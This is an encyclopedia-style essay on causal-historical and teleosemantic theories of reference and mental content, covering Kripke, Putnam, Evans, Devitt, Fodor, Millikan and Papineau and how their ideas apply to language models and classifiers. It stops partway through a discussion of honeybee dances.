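# Causal-Historical and Teleosemantic Theories of Content, and Their Application to AI Systems

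## What a theory of content has to explain

The content of a word, sentence or internal state is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. A theory of content explains how such things get their content, such as how the word "Paris" comes to stand for a city or how brain activity comes to represent a predator. Philosophers who ask whether AI systems have content have drawn on two families of theory in particular. Causal-historical theories hold that a word refers to a thing because its present use descends from earlier uses that began with that thing. Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of representing, where the function comes from selection or learning. Both began as accounts of people and other animals, and it is an open question how well they apply to language models or to classifiers, which sort cases into categories.

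Suppose that ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks exactly like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) adapts this pair of cases from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The trail isn't false, because the ants have said nothing about Peano or anyone else, even though a passer-by can read it as a sentence.

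If a language model produces the same sentence, it has produced either a falsehood about Peano, as Luke did, or marks that merely look like one. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words refer to Peano, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to him as a speaker does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also separate content from understanding, since a system's states could be about things in the world without the system knowing what they mean. Someone who doubts that language models understand anything can therefore still ask whether their sentences are true or false.

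Everyone in this dispute agrees about what "Peano" means in English, but they disagree about what it takes for a particular string of letters to have that meaning. What an expression refers to is a semantic question, and what makes it refer to that thing is a metasemantic one. David Lewis, who drew the distinction in 1970, warned that "only confusion comes of mixing" the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* compares them to two tasks for an anthropologist who studies table manners. The anthropologist can record which actions a community counts as rude, and can separately investigate what about the community puts those rules in force.

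*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021), a book-length attempt to apply the philosophy of language to AI, illustrates the same gap with a mortgage applicant named Lucie. An imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. The bank can tell her that the number represents her creditworthiness. When she asks what makes it represent that, the bank shows her the network's layers and connection weights, which don't help her understand.

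### The parts of a short sentence

Suppose the system gives its verdict as the sentence "Lucie is high risk". The name "Lucie" refers to Lucie. Reference is the relation between a name or other expression and the thing it picks out. The predicate "is high risk" denotes the property of being high risk. Predication is attributing that property to Lucie, which takes more than mentioning both. A sheet of paper with "Lucie" on one line and "high risk" on another mentions both but makes no claim about her. The whole sentence also has truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which it would be true. It is true if Lucie is high risk and false if she isn't.

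The rationale for these assignments goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Replacing "Lucie" with another name can make a true sentence false, so the natural candidate for the name's contribution is the person it stands for. The predicate must then contribute something that combines with a person to give a truth-value. In the simplest treatment, this is a function *f*, where *f*(*x*) = true if *x* is high risk and false otherwise. The sentence is true when *f*(Lucie) = true.

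But the function alone is too coarse. In W. V. Quine's standard example, the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" then correspond to the same function, since they are true of the same animals. Yet a person could believe that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about its kidneys. A predicate had better denote a property, then, because two properties can belong to exactly the same things. This difficulty can arise in practice with a classifier. If the high-risk applicants in its training records happened to be exactly the ones who had missed a card payment, the records alone don't show which of the two properties its label denotes.

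### Original content and content on loan

The trail in the sand does have a meaning of a sort, the one a literate passer-by gives it. Take the passer-by away and nothing is left but a shape. Content that an interpreter lends in this way is derived content, and content that an item has whether or not anyone interprets it is original content. (Coelho Mollo and Millière use the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for the same contrast.)

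Some philosophers define derived meaning differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* counts the meaning of the percent sign and of a stop sign's red octagon as derived because it comes from a collective arrangement, which a thought doesn't need. By that standard the meaning of Luke's message is derived too, since English is a collective arrangement. But its meaning doesn't depend on a reader. The message was false about Peano when Luke sent it, and it would have been false even if it had never arrived. For a language model, the important test is whether its output would still mean something with no reader to interpret it, which is the test that separates Luke from the ants. Output can pass that test even if it gets its meaning from other people's earlier use of the words.

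A photocopied letter is meaningful because a person wrote the original and meant something by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of what a language model generates has no such original, since the sentences are new and no person wrote them.

### Determinacy, error and circularity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions that any theory of content has to answer, one of status (why does this state have content at all?) and one of determination (why this content and no other?). Luke's message shows why the second question matters. If "Peano" in his message referred to the man who proved incompleteness, the message would be about Gödel and true. If it referred to nobody, there would be no definite claim to assess. The message is a mistake about Peano only if "Peano" refers to Peano. A theory of content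 therefore has to allow for misrepresentation, which means having false or inaccurate content, without treating it as a lack of content or as true content about something else.

The crudest causal theory can't account for error. On this theory, a mental state R has the content *an F is present* just in case Fs cause R and nothing else does. Suppose Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat. But since a fox has now caused the belief, its content can't be *there is a cat*. It has to be something like *there is a cat or a small fox*, which makes Joan's belief true. Any other apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so no belief of this type could be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

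Besides foxes, a dose of LSD or a question about what kind of animal is called Tom might trigger Joan's cat representation. Even when a cat is the cause, the pattern of light it casts on her retina is also a cause, and a theory has to explain why her belief is about the cat and not the pattern. Counting only causes under good viewing conditions excludes some of the unwanted causes but not the retinal pattern, which comes between cat and belief even in the best light. Explaining error and explaining why a representation has one determinate content are therefore the same task.

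A theory of content has to explain why something has the content it does without relying on other content that is left unexplained. Saying that Joan's belief is about cats because she has cats in mind doesn't meet this requirement, since having cats in mind is the very thing that needs explaining. Paul Grice's account of meaning explains what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intention to produce an effect in an audience. That may be right about speakers, but an intention has content too, and the account doesn't explain where that content comes from. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to further entries, and the learner never gets off what Harnad called the merry-go-round.

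Coelho Mollo and Millière require a theory of the most basic representations to mention only relations and processes that don't already involve meaning. Theories of less basic representations may appeal to meaning. For example, a theory of names may say that a speaker's use of a name gets its reference from earlier speakers' uses, as long as another theory explains how the name first came to refer.

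### Externalism

A theory of content could appeal only to what is inside the speaker, such as beliefs, mental images and the state of the brain. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the speaker or system, such as history, surroundings and community. Two thought experiments from the 1970s did most to spread this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* sets them out in detail.

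Putnam's thought experiment is set in 1750, before anyone knew the chemical composition of water. A distant planet, Twin Earth, is just like Earth, with a duplicate of each inhabitant, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A woman on Earth and her duplicate both say "Water is wet". The woman is talking about H₂O and her duplicate about XYZ. By hypothesis, nothing in their heads distinguishes the two liquids, so the difference in what they mean must come from the liquids around them.

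Tyler Burge's case varies the linguistic community instead of the chemistry. Larry believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His belief is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Burge then imagines a community where Larry has the same body, habits and experiences, but doctors apply the word "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including his thigh trouble. Burge argues that Larry's words there express a different belief, which is true.

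Both cases are compatible with thoughts being inside the skull. Donald Davidson made a comparison with sunburn, which is on the skin even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, a pattern of activity in a neural network could be entirely inside a computer even if what it represents depends on where the training data came from.

Not everyone accepts the lesson. Tim Crane objects that Larry has the same, wider concept in both communities, since he would behave identically in both, and that Burge has misdescribed his actual belief. Paul Boghossian imagines a Dry Earth whose people only hallucinate a clear liquid, and argues that externalists must accept implausible claims about what those people are thinking. Others distrust all intuitions about far-fetched planets. Luke's message is harder to explain away, because it seems plain that he has got something wrong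 about Peano, even though his one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel and not Peano.

Cappelen and Dever argue that searching a network's weights for the source of its content is like searching the threads of a dollar bill for the source of its value. The analogy is a good corrective, but it is stronger than externalism requires. As they acknowledge, a system's internal state may partly determine its content, with its surroundings determining the rest.

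### Two senses of "causal"

The outside facts that theorists appeal to are usually causal, but "causal theory" tends to mean different things in the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind. In the philosophy of language, a causal theory is normally about a word's history of use, the chain of speakers who passed a name on from the occasion when it was first given. Speakers needn't know this history. People can refer to Cicero while knowing next to nothing about him, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) observes, because they stand at the end of such a chain. In the philosophy of mind, a causal theory more often concerns a causal-informational relation, which is a causally produced correlation between a state and the world. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, and cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges in the scene.

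Correlation and historical connection can occur separately. The name "Emperor Kanmu" has a history leading back to a Japanese ruler of more than a thousand years ago, but using it today doesn't indicate that he is nearby. The activity of the edge-detecting cells correlates with edges, although it wasn't passed from speaker to speaker as a name is. The two also require different evidence. An experimenter can test a correlation by changing the scene and recording the cells, but learning a word's history requires tracing where it came from, which its current spelling and sound don't reveal. Evidence that a model's internal activity tracks some fact about the world is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model's words have the history a causal-historical theory requires.

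Correlation alone is also not enough for content. Every effect carries some information about its cause, so if that were enough, representations would be everywhere. This kind of information also can't be false. If spots indicate measles, the patient has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the system must use the correlation, and that a history of selection or learning must give the state the function of carrying that information. This kind of history is different from the history of a word passing from speaker to speaker.

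### How the systems learn

Language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then applies a penalty, typically −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that penalty. After many repetitions, words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the model is rewarded for predicting a falsehood that people often write just as it is for predicting a fact. Post-training adjusts the same parameters using examples of instructions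 carried out well, people's preferences between rival answers, or other rewards, some of which can depend on whether an answer is correct.

A classifier such as SmartCredit learns from labelled cases. Its designers feed it millions of old credit files and adjust its weights until its scores are close to those human assessors gave. Training rewards agreement with the assessors, even when they are wrong about who will repay.

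## How causal history fixes what a word refers to

Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people use his name to talk about him, so something must connect the name to the man. Until about 1970, the standard answer was that a speaker's knowledge of Napoleon makes the connection. The causal-historical theory grew out of criticism of that answer.

### The description theory

Frege and Bertrand Russell held that an ordinary name is short for a definite description, a phrase such as "the French emperor who lost at Waterloo" that fits exactly one thing. The name refers to whoever or whatever fits the description. This view would explain how astronomers could discover that Hesperus, a bright object in the evening sky, is Phosphorus, a bright object in the morning sky. Both are Venus, and if the two names did nothing but stand for Venus, it would be hard to see what there was to discover. On the description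 view, the names differ because they are short for different descriptions. The view would also explain why someone who asks whether Aristotle existed seems to be asking whether anyone did the things that people credit him with.

If a name meant a single description, however, "Aristotle" could mean "Plato's pupil" to one speaker and "Alexander's teacher" to another. And if it meant "the man who taught Alexander", it would be a tautology that Aristotle taught Alexander, but historians could discover that he didn't. John Searle and others therefore replaced the single description with a cluster. On this view, a speaker associates a name X with properties φ₁, …, φₙ, some of which count for more than others. X refers to the one object that has most of these properties, by weight. If no object does, or several do equally well, X refers to nothing.

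In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that it is fundamentally wrong to think a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description. A man in the street, asked who Richard Feynman is, may say that he is a physicist or something. That fits thousands of people, including Murray Gell-Mann, an equally eminent physicist of the time, but Kripke thinks the man is still talking about Feynman. Other speakers have a description that fits only one person, but it is circular. They know that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but can say only that relativity is Einstein's theory.

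Kripke's most famous case is about a description that fits the wrong person. In it, a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but his friend Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The only thing many people believe about Gödel is that he proved this theorem. On the description theory, these people refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel", so their statement that Gödel proved the theorem is true. Kripke argues that they are referring to Gödel and have said something false.

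A description can also fit nobody. Biblical scholars who believe that Jonah was a real person don't believe that a big fish swallowed him, or even that he preached in Nineveh. Everything most people believe about Jonah could be false of everyone who ever lived, and "Jonah" could still refer to a real man.

A sceptic who doesn't want to rely much on intuitions about the invented Schmidt story can look at real cases. The Feynman case is one, and mistakes like the one in the Schmidt story are common. Kripke often heard people say that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb, and he mentions Peano, whose famous axioms Richard Dedekind discovered first. People who believe that Columbus was the first to realise the earth is round are still talking about Columbus, not some ancient Greek.

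### Attempts to save descriptions

A description theorist cannot explain how a community refers to Gödel by saying that everyone uses "Gödel" to mean "the man to whom people generally attribute the proof", because people can attribute the proof to Gödel only if they already refer to him. If everyone used this description, they would be attributing the proof to whoever they attribute it to, and the name would never come to refer to anyone.

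Peter Strawson suggested that one speaker's reference can depend on another's, so that "Cicero" might mean "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". This avoids circularity as long as Jones has an independent way of picking Cicero out. Kripke objects that speakers forget where they learned a name. Suppose a speaker learned "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the Roman orator, but misremembers and thinks it came from Jones, who uses it for a notorious German spy. On Strawson's account, the speaker refers to the spy. Kripke says the speaker refers to the orator, because reference depends on where the speaker actually got the name.

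Later description theorists built this lesson into their descriptions. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, lists causal descriptions among their devices, such as "the person at the origin of the chain through which I acquired the name 'Gödel'". This description can't pick out the wrong man in the Schmidt case, because it gives the same referent as the causal theory. Kripke had anticipated this move, replying that such a description would occur only to a speaker who had mastered a complicated theory of reference, and that the theory itself would then explain how the name refers. His reply is hard to resist, because young children use names correctly without any idea of a communication chain. Raatikainen doubts whether description theorists and causal theorists agree on what question a theory of reference is supposed to answer.

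### Naming, passing on and intending

A communication chain begins when someone names a thing, an event Kripke calls an initial baptism. Usually the namer can perceive the thing and point to it, as parents do with a baby. But the namer can also pick it out with a description. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets, and he could have introduced "Neptune" as a name for whichever planet was doing so.

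The description fixes which planet the name refers to, but it isn't the name's meaning. Le Verrier could sensibly have believed that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, Neptune would have disturbed no other planet's orbit. Descriptions therefore still have a role in Kripke's account, mostly at the start of the chain. Some names have no identifiable baptism, and Kripke acknowledges in an addendum to *Naming and Necessity* that the picture is a simplification.

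The name then passes from speaker to speaker. The parents talk about the baby to their friends, the friends talk to other people, and decades later a stranger hears the name in a marketplace and starts using it. Devitt (2021) calls these steps "reference borrowings".

According to Kripke, someone who learns a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Suppose you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide it would be nice for your pet aardvark. Your use of the name is still causally connected to the emperor, since you would never have thought of it if nobody had talked about him. But when you call the aardvark "Napoleon", you aren't referring to the emperor, because you don't intend to keep the name's earlier reference.

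Kripke wasn't sure that adding this condition was enough. For example, a teacher might tell her class that George Smith squared the circle, using the first name that came into her head, which happens to be her neighbour's. The pupils intend to follow her usage, and a causal chain links their use of the name to the neighbour, but it's doubtful that they now have a false belief about him. If she tells them that an apple hit Newton, however, they do acquire a belief about Newton. Kripke thought the difference might have to do with the social purpose of names, which is to let people talk to one another about the same thing.

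Kripke said that he was offering a better picture and not a theory, partly because he was "sort of too lazy at the moment" to supply exact conditions. A deeper reason not to call it a theory is that it relies on a speaker's intention to keep the same reference, which already involves the notion of reference. The account therefore can't explain what reference is to someone who doesn't yet have that notion. It does explain how, once a word's reference is established, a speaker who knows almost nothing about the thing can still use the word to refer to it.

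### Words for kinds and the role of experts

Kripke extended the picture from names to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". Putnam independently reached similar conclusions in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Most earlier theorists had assumed both that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. Putnam's Twin Earth example shows that these assumptions can't both be true, because the woman on Earth and her duplicate were in the same psychological state, but one meant H₂O by "water" and the other meant XYZ.

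It may seem odd that "water" should have excluded XYZ in 1750, when no chemist could have told the difference. Putnam explains it by looking at how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. In symbols, for every possible situation *W* and every *x* in *W*:

*x* is water in *W* ↔ *x* is the same liquid as the actual sample.

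Whether something is the same liquid as the sample depends on important physical properties, which people may need centuries to discover. They can use the word "water" correctly in the meantime because the sample helps determine what the word refers to. If the teacher's glass turns out to contain gin, she will withdraw the definition, because she was assuming that the sample matched most of what her community calls water.

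Putnam imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold but that modern chemistry shows to be something else. An opponent could say that Archimedes would have been right, because "gold" then meant whatever passed the tests of the day. But if someone had melted the metal in front of him, it might have separated into two metals, and Archimedes himself would have had reason to doubt that it was gold. He was evidently trying to classify things by what they were really like, and he used his tests to do so. Putnam concedes that this depends on speakers' intentions, and that nobody can be certain that ancient Greek words worked like modern English ones.

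In one of Putnam's examples, he can't tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of each is the same, a common deciduous tree. Yet he still means elms by "elm" and beeches by "beech". Nothing in his head can explain the difference. On a planet where the two words were swapped, his exact duplicate would mean beeches by "elm".

Some members of a society wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers can use the word "gold" without learning the test, because they can rely on the people who know it. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many words depend on this kind of cooperation, though we tend to think of words as tools that one person can use alone.

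Not every word depends on experts in this way. "Chair" doesn't, and neither did "water" in 1750, when there were no experts on its composition. The liquid in speakers' surroundings, together with their practice of applying the word to the same liquid, fixed the extension of "water". The extension of "elm" also depends on surroundings, since somebody has to have dealt with elms, but Putnam's own use of the word referred to elms only because other people could recognise them.

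*Naming and Necessity* describes a similar dependence on the past. People who have never seen gold can refer to it because the word was passed down to them through a chain of speakers. Such a chain usually exists alongside present-day experts, but it could exist without them. If every botanist forgot how to recognise elms, the word "elm" would still have its history, but nobody could determine whether a given tree was an elm.

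### Names that change what they refer to

A name's reference can change without anyone intending it, even though the name's baptism is a past event and can't change. Gareth Evans gave a real example in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973). "Madagascar" was once a native name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. Unlike the aardvark's owner, he intended to follow local usage, yet the name now refers to the island.

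In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke replies that a present intention to refer to the island, by now shared by countless speakers, overrides the old intention to follow the natives' usage. But if many people's current use can make "Madagascar" refer to the island, why doesn't it make "Gödel" refer to Schmidt? Kripke thought an answer would have to distinguish intending to use a name for a particular object from merely believing that the object is the only one with a certain property. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) explains the difference between the cases with a similar distinction, between attitudes about a particular thing (*de re*) and attitudes towards whatever fits a condition (*de dicto*). Sailors could have the island itself in mind and call it Madagascar, whereas people who credit Gödel with the proof have never had Schmidt himself in mind. The paper dates the decisive shift in what "Madagascar"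 refers to to the sixteenth century.

Evans wanted a more thorough revision. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a handout on his paper, explains that he agreed with Kripke that a causal connection is necessary. Someone can't have a belief about an object merely by having in mind a property that only that object happens to have. In the handout's example, Tom believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian. The oldest living European is actually Giuseppe, an Italian Tom has never heard of. If fitting the description were enough, Tom would believe of Giuseppe that he is Norwegian, which is absurd. A uniquely fitting description isn't necessary either. A man can be in love with one of two identical twins even if he can't state anything that is true of her and not of her sister.

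But Evans thought Kripke had put the causal connection in the wrong place. In his example, a man in a pub joins a conversation about a certain Louis, who is in fact King Louis XIII of France. Later he forgets the conversation and says that he thinks Louis was a basketball player. On Kripke's picture, this remark is about the king. Evans found it almost magical that a baptism centuries ago could determine whom the speaker refers to when nothing else connects him to the king. For Evans, the causal connection that matters runs from the object's states and doings to the information that speakers associate with the name. The dominant source of that information is the object from which the most important part of it derives.

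Evans then defines what it is for a community to have a name for something. "NN" is a name of *x* if members of the community use it to refer to *x*, if it is common knowledge among them that they do, and if their success in referring relies on that knowledge and not on *x*'s fitting some description contained in the name. The first condition depends on the idea of a dominant source. People use "Madagascar" to refer to the island because the island is the source of most of what they believe about Madagascar. In Kripke's story, "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because Schmidt's proof is only one of the events behind what people say, and Gödel and his career led them to say it using the name "Gödel".

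Evans's "Turnip" case shows that a name used for the wrong person may come to refer to him or may keep its original referent. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger comes to live nearby as a hermit, and the village elders mistake him for Turnip. Younger villagers learn the name from them. While the elders are alive, Evans says, they are making a mistake, because the hermit isn't Turnip. After they die, whom the name refers to depends on what they told the younger villagers. If the younger villagers have heard only about the hermit, he is the dominant source of their information and "Turnip" has become his name. If the elders told them plenty of stories about the youth, the name may still be his. The villagers would then agree, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

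Evans's account handles Madagascar better than a theory that looks only at the first naming, but it has no formula for deciding which information is most important, and some mixtures of stories will have no clear dominant source. Evans also leaves the notion of a speaker's reference unanalysed. He agreed that it's easy to become able to use a name to refer to its bearer, but he set a much higher standard for being able to think about a particular thing. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these claims conflict if learning a name enables someone to think about its bearer, and that Evans's views need major changes as a result.

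Michael Devitt's solution keeps Kripke's chain but lets a name be connected to its bearer many times. His cat Nana got her name in a naming ceremony, but whenever someone sees her and uses the name, it is connected to her again. Devitt calls each of these connections a grounding, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* presents repeated grounding as the way to explain how a name's reference can change even though its original baptism can't. Thousands of sailors looked at the island and called it Madagascar. In time their groundings far outnumbered the old ones in the mainland, and the name came to refer to the island.

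The causal theory has therefore survived Evans's objection in a changed form. Michaelson (2022) defends another version designed to accommodate the objection, and separates the theory's semantic thesis from its metasemantic thesis, which is about what makes a name refer to its bearer. The shift in what "Madagascar" refers to bears most directly on the metasemantic thesis. A single unbroken chain of well-meaning speakers doesn't guarantee that a name still refers to what the first of them named.

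### Which kind a first naming picks out

Some problems with baptisms remain even with more groundings. *Naming and Necessity* describes a hypothetical baptism in which someone introduces "gold" as the name of the substance found in almost all of a collection of samples. The word "almost" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold, which people can later reject as not really gold. If the collection turns out to be a thorough mixture of substances, speakers may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or stop using the word.

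A harder problem is that even a good sample belongs to many kinds. Suppose someone points to a tiger and says "let's call that kind of thing a *tiger*". The animal is a member of its species, but it is also a cat, a predator, a mammal and an animal, and pointing at it doesn't determine which of these kinds the word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the namer must name the thing *as* a member of one particular kind. The problem also arises for names of individuals. When Nana's owner names her, the light reaching the owner's eyes comes from Nana's face at that moment, but "Nana" refers to the whole cat throughout her life.

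Putnam partly allows for this by supposing that a definition includes a general category, as in "this liquid is water" or "this animal is a tiger". That excludes the glass, but "animal" still doesn't decide between tigers and mammals. Pointing to more tigers doesn't help either, because every one of them is a mammal. It would help if speakers pointed to a lion and refused to apply the word, which suggests that corrections matter as much as samples. (A classifier's training cases also belong to many kinds at once.)

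Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded in 1987 that causes alone can't fix what a word refers to, and that a namer must also have in mind some description of the sort of thing being named. Some philosophers think that an explorer could name kangaroos while being radically wrong about what sort of thing they were, and requiring a description such as "animal" might make that impossible. The hybrid theory also takes for granted the content of the namer's thought that this is an animal.

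### Words and states without a named thing behind them

Besides Neptune, Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit that he thought was disturbing Mercury. It became known as Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. The word's history goes back to his calculations and no further, yet "Vulcan doesn't exist" is meaningful and true. On the view associated with John Stuart Mill, a name's meaning is just its role of designating its bearer, so "Vulcan" would have no meaning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests explaining a name's meaning by the particular kind of causal chain that fixes its reference. An empty name like "Vulcan" could still have a causal chain, even though the chain didn't start with a planet.

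Sainsbury discusses the name "Julius", which Evans made up for whoever invented the zip. If a committee invented it, nobody is Julius, but we can still understand the name. Sainsbury uses a logic in which every simple sentence containing a name without a bearer is false, so "Julius was tall" would be false and its negation true. This gives such sentences truth-values but doesn't explain why "Vulcan" and "Santa Claus" differ in content when neither refers to anything. That difference seems hard to explain without the descriptions that went with the names.

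Numbers raise a different difficulty because they don't cause anything, so the number 17 can't be the dominant source of anyone's information. The University of Washington handout proposes tracing the numeral back to the event in which someone introduced it, since events do have effects. It is less clear how such an event could give a word like "not" its meaning. A logician can introduce a new symbol for negation by listing when sentences containing it are true, but she has to use words such as "if" and "false" in the list. "And", "not" and "every" all have long histories, but children who learn these words learn how they affect the truth of whole sentences, and a chain leading back to a named object doesn't explain that.

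Kripke's causal account covers only some general expressions. He meant it for terms for natural kinds and for phenomena such as heat and light, and he allowed that words like "foolish" and "fat" may simply express properties. "High risk" looks more like "foolish" than like "gold", since there is no obvious hidden structure that all high-risk borrowers share. Even if causal history did connect "high risk" with a property and "Lucie" with Lucie, it would not explain predication, because two expressions can each have such a history without combining to make a claim.

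Finally, some representations, such as Joan's cat representation, have never belonged to a chain of speakers. Communication chains depend on states like these, since parents have to see the baby they are naming, and a listener has to intend to use the name as they do. If perceptions and intentions get their content from history, it must be a different kind of history.

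## How function fixes what a state represents

A chain of speakers can't give Joan's cat representation its content, and the crude causal theory can't explain how she could mistake a fox for a cat. Switching from causes to correlations doesn't solve this disjunction problem. Suppose her state R represents whatever it makes most probable. By the laws of probability,

P(cat or fox | R) ≥ P(cat | R),

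because whenever a cat is present, it is also true that a cat or a fox is present. "Cat or fox" is therefore always at least as good a candidate as "cat". Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds that a brain state usually correlates best with other brain states, such as the ones that cause it. On a pure correlation theory, Joan's belief would be about her own visual system.

### Learning periods and dependent causes

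Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that what a state responds to during learning fixes its content. A teacher corrects Joan until only cats set off her state, so if a fox sets it off later, she has made an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Jerry Fodor. The first is that learning has no clear end, since people keep refining their concepts all their lives. The second is that a fox would also have set off the state if it had turned up just before the training ended, so Joan may have learned to detect cats or foxes. Replying that the teacher meant her to learn about cats would explain the content of Joan's state by appealing to the content of the teacher's own thoughts.

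Fodor proposed that some causes depend on others. Foxes cause Joan's state only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but cats would go on causing it even if foxes didn't. On his theory, R represents cats if it is a law that cats cause R, and if anything else that causes R does so only because cats do. The dependence must also hold at the present moment, and not just as a matter of history. (A bell makes Pavlov's dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.)

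An electrode in the right place could make the same neurons fire whether or not cats had any effect on them, which breaks Fodor's rule. Fodor also needs to explain why foxes' effect on those neurons should depend on cats' effect. The obvious explanation is that Joan mistakes foxes for cats, but that already assumes her state is about cats.

Another approach is to appeal to what a state is for. The height of the column in a mercury thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Which of the two it measures depends on its purpose. A person decides the purpose of a thermometer, but nobody decided what Joan's neurons are for, so a theory that appeals to their purpose must rely on purposes that nobody intended.

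### What a heart is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. The selected-effect theory of functions, also called the etiological theory, explains this difference by evolutionary history. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood, unlike making noise, helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a 1991 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander says roughly that the function of a body part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that raised their owners' fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

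A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because its ancestry hasn't changed. This appeals to anyone trying to explain error, because if a heart's function were just whatever it can do now, a heart that couldn't pump wouldn't be failing at anything. A trait can also have a function it rarely performs. Almost every sperm dies without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still the function of sperm. Traits can lose functions too. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection once favoured for flight, which is why some philosophers count only recent selection.

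Selection can preserve learned behavior as well as genes. A child who claps and sees a parent smile will clap again, and Shea takes the clapping to have acquired the function of making the parent smile, whatever role evolution played. Saying that a heart or a clap is "supposed to" do something in this sense describes why it is there and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

Teleosemantics grounds content in functions like these, but its supporters disagree about which function matters. One mechanism produces a representation and another uses it, and their functions can imply different contents.

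### Alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear these calls, the monkeys run up trees, look up or look down, respectively. Papineau (2016) uses the calls in *Teleosemantics* to introduce two terms from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and a monkey that reacts to it is a consumer.

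Papineau's account of content starts with the consumer. Suppose a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve some end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures B will achieve E. For one of the calls, B is looking up and E is staying alive. Looking up keeps a monkey alive when there is an eagle overhead, so the call means *eagle*. The cause of the producer's call is not part of the account.

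A teleosemantic theory therefore allows for an alarm call that is usually wrong. Suppose a needless glance reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit and an undetected eagle reduces it by 1,000. Calling increases expected fitness whenever the chance of an eagle is above about 1 in 1,000. If most calls come when the chance is 1 in 100, clouds and aeroplanes will set off about 99% of them. The call still means *eagle*, because monkeys benefited from looking up only when there was an eagle, and that benefit preserved the call. This conclusion would be hard to reach with a theory that bases the call's meaning on what usually causes it.

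Falsehood can sometimes be useful in itself. Perhaps most people overrate their own social standing and are more enterprising as a result. Papineau doesn't vouch for the psychology, but he replies that such a belief has two functions, just as large ears can serve both for hearing and for losing heat. It keeps up morale, and it guides action towards whatever the person currently wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs the belief to be true. Papineau holds that the action-guiding function fixes the belief's content. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a theorist must identify the right function before determining what a belief is about.

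Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. If a vervet's visual system produces a certain brain state when it detects an eagle, and its motor system responds by raising the animal's head, the brain state means *eagle* for the same reason the call does.

### Millikan's mapping rules

Millikan's own theory, first set out in 1984, adds that a representation belongs to a system of related ones. When a honeybee returns from a source of nectar, it performs a dance whose direction and duration vary with the nectar's position, and the watching bees fly off accordingly. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. A rule connects every possible dance with a location, so even a dance that no bee has performed before can direct the others to the right place.

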